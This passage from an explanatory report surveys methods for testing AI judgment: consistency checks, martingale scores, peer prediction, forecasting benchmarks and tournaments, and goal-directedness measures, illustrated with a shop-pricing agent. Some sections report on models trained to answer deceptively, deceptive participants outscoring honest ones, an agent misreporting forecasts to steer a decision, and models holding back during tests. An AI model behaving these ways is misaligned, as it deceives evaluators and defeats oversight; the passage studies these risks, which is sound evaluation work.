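$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right)$$

Probabilities of 50% and 60% score about 0.01 this way, which is the threshold Paleka and colleagues used for failing a check. The sum of 89% and 1% is also 10 points away from 100%, but that pair scores about 0.06 because an error of that size matters more when the system is nearly certain.

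By this standard, on a set of questions from forecasting websites, o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its day, failed 58% of the checks on opposites and 56% of the checks on rewording. Newer models have replaced all the models tested in both studies, so the failure rates are out of date.

Paleka and colleagues also tested whether consistency predicts accuracy. They gave several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, questions about events whose outcomes had since become known. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

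Inconsistency across all ten rules had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions based on news articles. However, models that are better at everything may be both more consistent and more accurate. Errors on a general-knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, so inconsistency was only a slightly better predictor. Inconsistency on the conditional probability check alone had much higher correlations, 0.92 and 0.71. For the check on opposites, the correlation was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

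A system can also pass some checks without knowing anything, since answering 50% to every question satisfies the rules on opposites and rewording. Attempts to repair inconsistency may not help either. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy particular rules and found no reliable improvement in accuracy or on the other rules. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question, strong violations on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those on rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

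### Predictable changes of mind

If an agent expects new evidence to raise its confidence on average, it should already be more confident. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that a £12 umbrella will drive regulars away, and it is about to read some customer comments. It thinks the comments are equally likely to be angry, which would raise its estimate to 60%, or calm, which would lower it to 20%. These average to 40%, which matches its current estimate, so its estimates are consistent. If they averaged to 50%, the agent would already have reason to raise its current estimate.

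In general, for a claim $H$ and evidence $E$ that could turn out in several ways $e$:

$$\mathbb{E}[P(H \mid E)] = \sum_e P(e)\,P(H \mid e) = P(H)$$

A rational judge can change their mind a lot, but they can't predict the direction of the change from their present opinion. Mathematicians call a sequence of estimates with this property a martingale.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test that needs no correct answers. They recorded a model's belief $b$ before and after a step of reasoning on many questions, and fitted a straight line to the changes:

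$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{before}} + \varepsilon$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the score, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. A positive slope means beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. With a slope of 0.1, two beliefs that start 50 points apart end up 5 points further apart on average.

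The study covered six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and three kinds of question: forecasts, whether a conference should accept a scientific paper, and opinions from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to argue against their views. GPT-4o rated how strongly the models' reasoning supported the claim. Its ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people, who each checked 20 or fewer problems.

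When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject had positive slopes. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for the forum's opinions, so entrenchment was strongest where correct answers were least available. Telling models to think critically reduced entrenchment for forecasts but not for the other two subjects. When two copies of a model debated instead, none of the 18 slopes for forecasts differed significantly from zero, but the slopes for paper reviews were often large.

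Random errors in the ratings can't explain the positive slopes, because they push the slope down. If GPT-4o rates an initial belief too high by chance, its next rating will tend to be lower. But models may also write cautiously at first and more firmly near the end, so the test could be measuring writing style. Or their first answers may be too cautious, so that good reasoning moves them further in the same direction. Such reasoning should improve accuracy, but He and colleagues found that forecasts were less accurate in set-ups with slopes further from zero. They did not demonstrate the same link for paper reviews.

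A slope of zero doesn't prove good reasoning either. A judge who ignores all evidence never changes their mind and so has a slope of exactly zero, as does a judge who becomes 10 points more confident about everything. The tester can rule out the first case by adding evidence that ought to matter and checking that the judge's belief changes. The intercept $\beta_0$ helps to detect the second.

### Peer prediction

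Peer prediction scores a judge's answer by how much information it carries about other judges' answers. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, is a well-known version for surveys. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer, and an answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted:

$$\text{score for an answer} = \log\frac{\text{actual share}}{\text{predicted share}}$$

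Suppose 40% of shopkeepers would charge £12 for the umbrella, but they had all expected only 25% to do so. An answer of £12 scores log(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, while £8 scores log(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. Shopkeepers also earn points for accurately predicting how others will answer. Someone who favours £12 will treat their own opinion as a sign that others share it, and so will expect £12 to be more popular than most people think. They therefore expect the honest answer to score best. However, this method rewards honest answers even when they reflect poor judgment.

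Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied a related method to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer, $A_t$, before and after reading another's, $A_s$. The author of $A_s$ earns

$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

If reading the shop agent's memo raises the expert's probability for another agent's answer from 20% to 40%, the memo scores log 2, or 0.69. A memo that lowers the probability from 20% to 10% scores −0.69. Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone starts with the same background beliefs, no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. If background beliefs differ, this still holds approximately when there are enough varied participants and experts.

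The peer-prediction method was tested on 37,079 questions from existing benchmarks, with the answer keys used only to check the results. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to give deceptive answers, then trained again to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Ordinary grading by a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well as a training signal.

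Small experts may work better because they can't solve the questions themselves. A strong expert can often predict an answer without help, so a truthful memo adds little. In another comparison, peer-prediction scores correlated with answer correctness at 0.19 when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters and at −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Ordinary grading by a 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.24, so peer prediction isn't always better.

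The method can also fail when too many participants are deceptive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two participants were deceptive. A much smaller expert was less affected. Honest mistakes that models share could have a similar effect, since an answer based on a common misconception helps predict other answers based on it.

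The differences between subjects are the biggest concern for testing judgment. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing an expert by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers, but an expert that works well on maths problems could still be useless for deciding what to charge for an umbrella.

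## Scoring judgment on outcomes that arrive later

Evaluators can use later events to score some of a system's judgments, such as the shop agent's forecast of an 80% chance of selling out of umbrellas on Saturday. Consistency checks catch probabilities that contradict each other, but evaluators need outcomes to tell whether consistent probabilities are accurate.

### Setting up the test

A forecasting test has five steps.

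1. Write questions with fixed resolution rules. "Will a £12 umbrella upset the regulars?" has no clear answer. "Will at least 5 of the 30 regulars buy nothing between Sunday and next Saturday, according to the till records?" does, because it gives a number, a deadline and a source.
2. Record every forecaster's probabilities before the event, as close to the same time as possible.
3. Keep the outcome, and the other forecasters' answers, away from the system.
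4. Score all the forecasts by one rule, and decide in advance what to do about questions that a forecaster skips or that turn out to be ambiguous. Even experienced question writers produce some of these. Metaculus, a forecasting website, had to cancel 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament for AI systems.
5. Compare the scores with a base rate (how often such events usually happen), a crowd and experts.

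Testing forecasts requires many questions, because a single outcome can't show that an 80% forecast was wrong. Events with an 80% chance fail to happen a fifth of the time.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, which Paleka and colleagues used to measure accuracy, can be written with $q_i$ for each forecast probability and $o_i$ for its outcome (1 or 0):

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - o_i)^2$$

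Suppose the agent gives an 80% chance that umbrellas will sell out, a 60% chance that the supermarket will cut its coffee price and a 10% chance that a delivery will be late. Only the first event happens. The score is (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.137, and lower scores are better.

The rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes the chance is $p$ but reports $q$, the expected score is

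$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the second is smallest when $q = p$. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects to score 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by saying 50% and 0.30 by saying 100%. If the tester used the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%, and so would get a better expected score by exaggerating.

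A good score requires both calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. Agent A says 30% every day. Agent B says 90% on 20 days, and it rains on 18 of them. B says 15% on the other 80 days, and it rains on 12 of them. Agent C says 100% on the same 20 days and 0% on the rest.

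| Agent | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Calibration error here is the average squared gap between each probability the agent gave and how often it rained on the days it gave that probability. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that frequency and the overall 30%. The Brier score equals the calibration error, minus the discrimination, plus 0.21, which measures how unpredictable the rain is for someone who knows only the base rate. Agent A is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to order umbrellas, and adjusting its probabilities would not change that. Agent C is overconfident, which a tester could correct with such an adjustment.

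A forecaster can earn a respectable score using base rates alone. In Metaculus's spring tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no", so anyone who had known this in advance and answered 33% every time would have scored about 0.22.

### Leakage

Leakage means that information about the outcome reaches the forecaster. Testers would like to use past events because the outcomes are already known, but a model may have seen them in training. A model that can search the web may also find a page updated since the event. The choice of questions can also leak the outcome, as when a tester asks whether a particular bank will fail only because the tester knows that it did.

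A tester can reduce the risk by using a model whose training data ends before the events and giving it only a frozen archive of earlier documents. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes AI forecasting startups doing something similar, feeding their systems snapshots of old data and rerunning the same questions repeatedly. Rerunning questions is useful for development, but a startup that tries 50 sets of instructions and keeps the best will have fitted its system partly to the quirks of those questions, so it needs new ones for the final test.

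Questions about the future prevent this kind of leakage, but evaluators must wait for the outcomes, and nobody can repeat the test exactly. An AI system could still copy human forecasts, so Metaculus hid its professionals' forecasts from the systems competing against them.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is a benchmark of questions about the future, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). According to Epoch AI, it collects new questions and outcomes every night. Software creates the dataset questions by filling in templates with data such as share prices and economic statistics. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often concern one-off events.

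The main human comparison is with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead.

An earlier report from the Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave the best model, GPT-4.5, a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

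The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it, then collects forecasts from several language models. Another model reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results don't establish either a difference in accuracy or equal accuracy, but FRI says the evidence fits parity better than an AI lead.

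FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with a fixed record of how superforecasters performed in the past. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection is sound. FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

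Good Judgment also objected that dataset questions favour AI because they reward looking up a lot of data and calculating base rates. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) pointed out that in April, superforecasters still led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions too.

But forecasters receive the current market price with each market question, so they could do well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared the price with the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Of those with enough results, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, about 26 of 527 forecasters exactly as good as the price would appear to beat it at the usual 5% threshold.

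Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the market price. Both may be excellent forecasters, since the price combines the views of many people with money at stake. But results on the market questions don't yet show that either adds anything to what the crowd already knows. Hiding the price from a system would test whether it can forecast well without the crowd's help.

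### Forecasting tournaments

Metaculus compares AI systems (bots) with ten professional forecasters on the same new questions, so the human baseline isn't out of date. In spring 2026, both groups answered 99 shared questions. Metaculus chose a team of the ten best bots based on their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't affect the selection. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

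The head-to-head score uses logarithms instead of squares:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \ln\frac{\text{bots' probability for what happened}}{\text{professionals' probability for what happened}}$$

Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the professionals give it 75%. The bots score −22 if it happens and +47 if it doesn't, because they gave the second outcome 40% and the professionals gave it only 25%. This rule also rewards honest probabilities, and it penalizes confident mistakes more severely than the Brier score does.

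| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the probability the bots gave to what happened was typically 18% lower than the professionals'. At −0.26, it was less than 1% lower. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap, which implies a margin of error of about 6 points. Either side could be slightly ahead, but a gap as large as those of early 2025 is very unlikely.

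The professionals could discuss the questions and had three days to answer them. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes, so they may have had more recent news. The professionals still did better individually. In summer, four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in spring. Combining more bots didn't help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

The bots' success depends on more than the underlying models. Metaculus also runs its own simple bots, which do a web search and give the results to a model with standard instructions. Metaculus reports that the best of these came 18th out of 173 bots in spring. Until then, at least one of its bots had reached the top ten in every tournament.

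Some bots also gained points without forecasting better. When a question with a whole-number answer allowed decimals, they put all their probability on the whole numbers. People who had to draw their forecasts on a screen couldn't easily do the same. Metaculus converted such questions to a format that removed the advantage.

On September 5th, 2026, an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots. Hindustan Times reports that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang estimates that he built the winner in under 150 hours, and he spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. His AI beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

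The people it beat may not have been the world's best forecasters, and they competed for only $5,000 in prizes. Metaculus let them use AI tools as long as they made the final decisions themselves, so the Cup didn't cleanly separate people from machines. Metaculus adds about four questions a week, or around 70 over the Cup's four months, and averages scores over time, which may favour bots that can update their forecasts constantly.

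Luck matters more for coming first than for achieving a good average score. A contestant who cares only about winning may do better by exaggerating their forecasts, since honest probabilities maximise the expected score but not the chance of beating hundreds of rivals. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such placings to exhibition results, although its author works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. But Liang's bot was also leading a separate AI-only tournament at the time, so luck alone is unlikely to explain its placing.

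Good forecasts may also come from research more than from judgment. Telling the Future argues that AI makes up for weaker judgment by doing research in half an hour that would take a person a week. Preseen's system, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. Such research is valuable to anyone who wants a forecast, but a tester who wants to measure judgment could give people and systems the same evidence and no web access, then see who weighs it better.

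### Predicting research results

Forecasting can also test research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. A tester collects pairs of ideas with the same measurable goal, such as two ways of making a model better at maths. Someone then tries both with the same budget. Before the results are public, the system and several researchers in the field estimate the probability that the first idea will do better.

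Scoring a system's choices against later outcomes requires many experiments. With 100 pairs of ideas, a system that picks the better idea 60% of the time has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That is barely enough to distinguish it from guessing, and not enough to rank it against a researcher who gets 65%. Using published results takes fewer resources, but the system's training data may include them, and researchers publish successes more often than failures.

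The tester also has to decide whether the system should predict success or popularity. An experiment comparing two methods measures success, while conference acceptance and citations partly measure popularity. A paper from a famous laboratory can attract many citations even if its method later fails. Acceptance is also partly luck, as the NeurIPS experiments with two committees showed.

An evaluator can test whether a system predicts citations or performance by hiding the authors' names and scoring the same predictions against both outcomes. Suppose the system picks the more cited of two ideas 70% of the time and the better-performing one 50% of the time. It has learned what researchers like, but it predicts what works no better than chance. Neither score shows whether an idea was important, because a method can beat its rival on a problem that hardly matters.

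### Good decisions and lucky ones

Even with accurate forecasts, the owner still has to decide which outcomes are worth having, for example whether a higher profit justifies annoying some regulars. Telling the Future adds that a single probability is rarely enough for a decision, because people also need to know why something is likely, what would change it and what the alternatives are.

A good decision can turn out badly. Suppose a shop is considering a large order of umbrellas for a weekend with an 80% chance of rain. The order would make £120 if it rains and lose £40 if it doesn't, so the expected profit is 0.8 × £120 − 0.2 × £40, or £88. If the weekend is dry, the shop loses £40, but the order was still sensible. An agent that placed the same order without checking the forecast might make £120 on a rainy weekend and look better.

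To tell skill from luck, the tester should save what the agent knew, which options it considered and what it expected from each. Experts can then grade the decision without knowing how it turned out, while the tester scores the agent's probabilities against the outcomes of many decisions. Those decisions should be reasonably independent, because ten large umbrella orders in one unusually dry month are closer to one piece of bad luck than to ten mistakes.

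Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that top forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. Some experts think this may be one large error repeated across related questions, while others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical base rates works badly for AI. More questions about AI progress from the same years wouldn't easily show which explanation is right.

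### The option nobody chose

Nobody can observe what would have happened at a price the shop didn't charge, and comparing a Saturday at £12 with an earlier day at £8 can mislead. The agent charges £12 only when it rains, and rain keeps some regulars at home whatever umbrellas cost. The till records are enough to predict how many regulars will come if the price is £12, which is a conditional question, but not how many will stay away because of that price, which is a causal question.

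Astral Codex Ten describes an attempt to test both ordinary and causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game. FRI's researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on to see what follows from each choice. Performance in a game may not carry over to the real world, but the comparison could show how much accuracy a system loses on causal questions. In an earlier FRI test, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

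Occasionally, someone else pursues an option that an AI system did not choose. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the human authors had pursued ideas like the ones the AI agents abandoned, so their papers gave some indication of where that work might have led.

In a real shop, whenever the agent and an experienced shopkeeper suggest different prices, the owner can toss a coin to decide whose price to use. Rainy days, holidays and other influences then affect the results of both about equally, so the difference in average results estimates the effect of following the agent instead of the shopkeeper.

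Suppose the agent and the shopkeeper disagree on 60 mornings, and profit averages £150 on the 30 days that use the agent's price and £130 on the 30 that use the shopkeeper's. If daily profit typically varies by about £50, the margin of error on the £20 difference is £25, so the agent may be no better. With 240 mornings, the margin would fall to about £13. The comparison is also valid only if one day's price doesn't affect the next day's results. If regulars who resent paying £12 on Saturday stay away on Sunday, the owner should randomise whole weeks instead, which takes much longer.

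Randomising the price can also discourage an agent from misreporting its forecasts. Suppose the agent forecasts the profit at each price, the owner picks the price with the higher forecast, and the tester scores only the forecast for that price. An agent that favours £12 can forecast a very low profit at £8, and that forecast will never be tested because the owner won't charge £8. The owner can prevent this by giving £8 a 10% chance of being chosen every morning, regardless of the forecasts. When £8 is chosen, the tester counts the agent's error ten times, so the expected penalty is the same as if the £8 forecast were tested every morning. However, the owner has to accept a price that looks worse about one morning in ten, and a few heavily weighted days can dominate the results.

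None of this works well for rare or irreversible decisions. The owner can toss a coin to set umbrella prices, but probably wouldn't toss one to decide whether to close the shop.

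## Measuring whether behaviour is directed at a goal

A system's results alone don't show whether it is pursuing a goal. Suppose a shop owner tells an AI agent to protect the profit margin. If the margin falls, the agent may be unable to compare supplier invoices, or it may have been able to compare them and failed to do so. If the margin holds, the agent may have weighed its costs every morning, or it may have added the same 60% markup it adds to everything, whatever the owner asks for.

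One way to tell whether an agent is pursuing a goal or acting from habit is to change the goal's value. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) takes from psychology the idea that habits respond little to the value of a goal, while goal-directed behaviour depends on what an action will bring about. If the owner announces that the shop is closing for a refit and the stock must go, an agent working towards the owner's goal will cut its prices, while one acting from habit will keep adding 60%.

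### Dennett's test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. We can apply this test without taking a view on what happens inside the system.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The tester first picks a decision to study and a utility function $U$, which scores each outcome by its value to a system with the goal in question.

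The tester then works out how a system with that goal would behave. Real agents make mistakes, so the tester considers every level of success a system could reach. For each level, the tester takes the most random ("maximum entropy") behaviour that would reach it, which avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and how well it achieves that goal.

Finally, the tester finds which of these models best predicts the system's actual choices, and compares its predictions with a guess that all the options are equally likely. For a single choice among $k$ options, the score is

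$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \frac{1}{k}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta U(d,s)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta U(d',s)}}$$

Here $s$ is what the system observes, $d$ is its choice, $U(d,s)$ is the expected utility of that choice, and $\beta$ is how closely its behaviour follows the goal. When $\beta$ is zero, the system chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is very large, it always takes the best option. For a series of decisions, the total score is the sum of the scores for each decision.

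MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse in a maze, with cheese equally often on the left and on the right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The model that best predicts this mouse gives it an 80% chance of going towards the cheese, so the average logarithm of the model's predictions is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Giving each direction a 50% chance would make the average log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

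| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The score measures how much evidence the behaviour gives for the goal. If the mouse makes ten moves and eight are towards the cheese, that record is about seven times as probable under the goal model as under coin tosses.

As the last row shows, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs towards it. A tester can fix this by putting a minus sign on the score of any system that does worse than chance. Other confusions are harder to remove. A mouse with a poor sense of smell and a mouse that often gets distracted get the same score if both find the cheese 80% of the time, as they may. A mouse that follows a light will score 0.69 for pursuing cheese as long as the light always shines above the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge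 that their score applies only to the situations tested, and suggest that changing the situation could separate real goals from ones that happen to fit the behaviour.

The measure also can't distinguish means from ends. Suppose the agent's decisions affect coffee sales only through the price labels. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the agent will then score at least as high for goal-directedness toward the labels as toward sales, even if sales are its final goal.

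Reaching an easy goal is little evidence that an agent was pursuing it, even if the agent behaved perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues tested simulated agents on a grid of 40 squares. As they enlarged the target area, the best possible agent's score for goal-directedness fell, because more ways of moving would have reached the target by accident. Similarly, if a shop agent keeps its margin above 5% in a month when any sensible price would have done so, that is little evidence that it was aiming for that margin.

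The result also depends on what the tester chooses to measure. A system that always responds to the same situation in the same way gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would be pointless. A system that is pursuing a goal can also score close to zero if the tester does not think to measure that goal.

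In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that such problems are more fundamental. In one of their examples, the maze contains no cheese, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as a mouse wandering, and MEG scores both zero. They also ask how finely a goal should be described. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese or any food. The tester can swap the cheese for bread to see whether the mouse wants only cheese, but there will always be other descriptions to rule out.

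Other agents make the calculation much harder. If the shop and the café next door set their prices in response to each other, a price cut could be a mistake or a bluff. To predict it, the tester has to model what the agent expects the café to do, which depends on what the café expects the agent to do. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and that a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system.

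MacDermott and colleagues partly accept this objection, since they describe their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. The objection is strong against any claim to have found a system's one true goal, but it matters less when a tester names the goal in advance and compares how closely two agents follow it, as long as both face the same decisions.

### Comparing results with ability

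Everitt and colleagues deal with the confusion between goals and ability by measuring ability separately. They calculate goal-directedness, or how fully a system uses its abilities, as

$$\text{GD} = \frac{A - B}{C - B}$$

$A$ is the system's average result on the task, $B$ is the average result of acting at random, and $C$ is the best average result the system could achieve by using its abilities fully.

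Suppose a tester scores the shop's agent out of 100 for choosing suppliers. Random choices would score 20. Separate tests of how well the agent reads invoices and compares prices suggest that it could score 80. It actually scores 65, so its goal-directedness is (65 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 0.75. A second agent does the job better, scoring 70, but it had the ability to score 95. Its goal-directedness is only 0.67 because it used a smaller share of its ability.

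A system that does as well as its abilities allow gets a 1, even if the result is poor. A score above 1 means the tester underestimated the system's abilities.

The tests used a simulated table with three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but the readings had random errors of around 10%, so it could estimate the height more accurately by averaging several of them.

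| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, as equal as possible | Listing the arrangements, evaluating them and picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and also build the towers, despite random disturbances | The same three, plus building a given arrangement |
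| Combined | Measure the blocks first, then plan and build | All five |

For the first task, Everitt and colleagues asked each model, in separate runs, only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran simulations that added errors of that size to the true heights, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest and recorded the height of the resulting tower. The average of 10,000 simulations shows how the model would do if it measured as carefully during the larger task as it did when it only had to measure.

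Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

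GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a given arrangement almost perfectly when that was their only task, but did no better than the other models when they had to both plan and build. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the score reflects something about the model as well as the task.

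Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. The first prompt improved its towers a little and the second made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below the level predicted from its measuring ability.

The shortfall could have other causes. Models often do worse as the context fills up, so the researchers led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time within a single long session. The models generally did better this way than when left to do the whole task, so length alone doesn't explain the gap. In the records, the models also nearly always identified measuring as the first step. But developers may have trained them to keep their answers short or finish quickly. A model trained this way may be faithfully pursuing a goal other than the one in its instructions.

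The method assumes that a model tries hard on the small tasks. If a model were careless on those too, the method would underestimate its ability and therefore overestimate its goal-directedness.

In the forum post *GDM paper*, Thomas Kwa objects that models already score close to the maximum on the test. He puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95%, and even GPT-4 above 70%, so the test can't show whether later models are more goal-directed than Claude 3.7. Everitt and colleagues stress that most models fell short, but add that the best two scored too close to full marks to be sure that they did. Both accounts are consistent with a test that separated the models of early 2025 but would need harder tasks to separate newer ones.

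Harder tasks are difficult to find because, as Kwa also objects, the task must divide cleanly into parts, and the tester must be able to calculate the result of the whole from the results of the parts. Stacking blocks meets this condition, but running a shop doesn't, because nobody has a formula for calculating a month's profit from skill at reading invoices and handling complaints. Everitt and colleagues hope that a score from simple tasks will predict behaviour on other tasks, but all their evidence comes from tasks with blocks.

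Kwa still thinks the method could help detect models that hold back during tests. An unexpectedly low score would be a warning sign, but the method would miss a model that held back equally on the small tasks.

### Looking inside the system

A system can also fail because it has the facts wrong. An agent that misreads an invoice and picks the more expensive supplier may still be acting to protect the profit margin. To tell whether it was, a tester needs to know what the agent believed.

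In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure goal-directedness from a model's internal representations. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a square grid and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares across and ranged from open floors to mazes. A search program worked out the shortest routes.

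The model's moves followed a shortest route 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids, 78.7% on the largest and 66.6% in full mazes. Rotating or mirroring the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests the model wasn't following a fixed habit, such as a preference for turning right.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key, though under 3% of its moves were wrong. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned from text about games that keys matter. In a third grid with two equally short routes, it passed through the square with the key in 67.3% of runs. Its success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without, but with only about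 100 pairs of runs, a gap that small could easily be chance.

Arghal and colleagues used probes to look for internal evidence. A probe is a small program that learns to predict some fact from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Their probe took the activations and the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. It was right for about 70% of squares, and up to 76% on one size of grid. Even on the largest grids, the predicted positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average.

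Together, these predictions give a rough map of what the model seems to believe. If the goal is straight ahead but the decoded map puts it ahead and to the left, a move to the left makes sense as an attempt to reach it. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

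That figure is hard to interpret by itself, because a move that is wrong on one map has some chance of being right on another. Over all moves, about 87% of the model's choices were right on the true grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded one. When the researchers accepted several possible positions from the probe for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps matched more moves than the true grid did, but every extra position also makes more moves count as right.

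Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves together. Using activations recorded after the model had reasoned about the problem, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Using activations recorded before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The activations therefore contained some information about the model's later moves, but not a complete plan.

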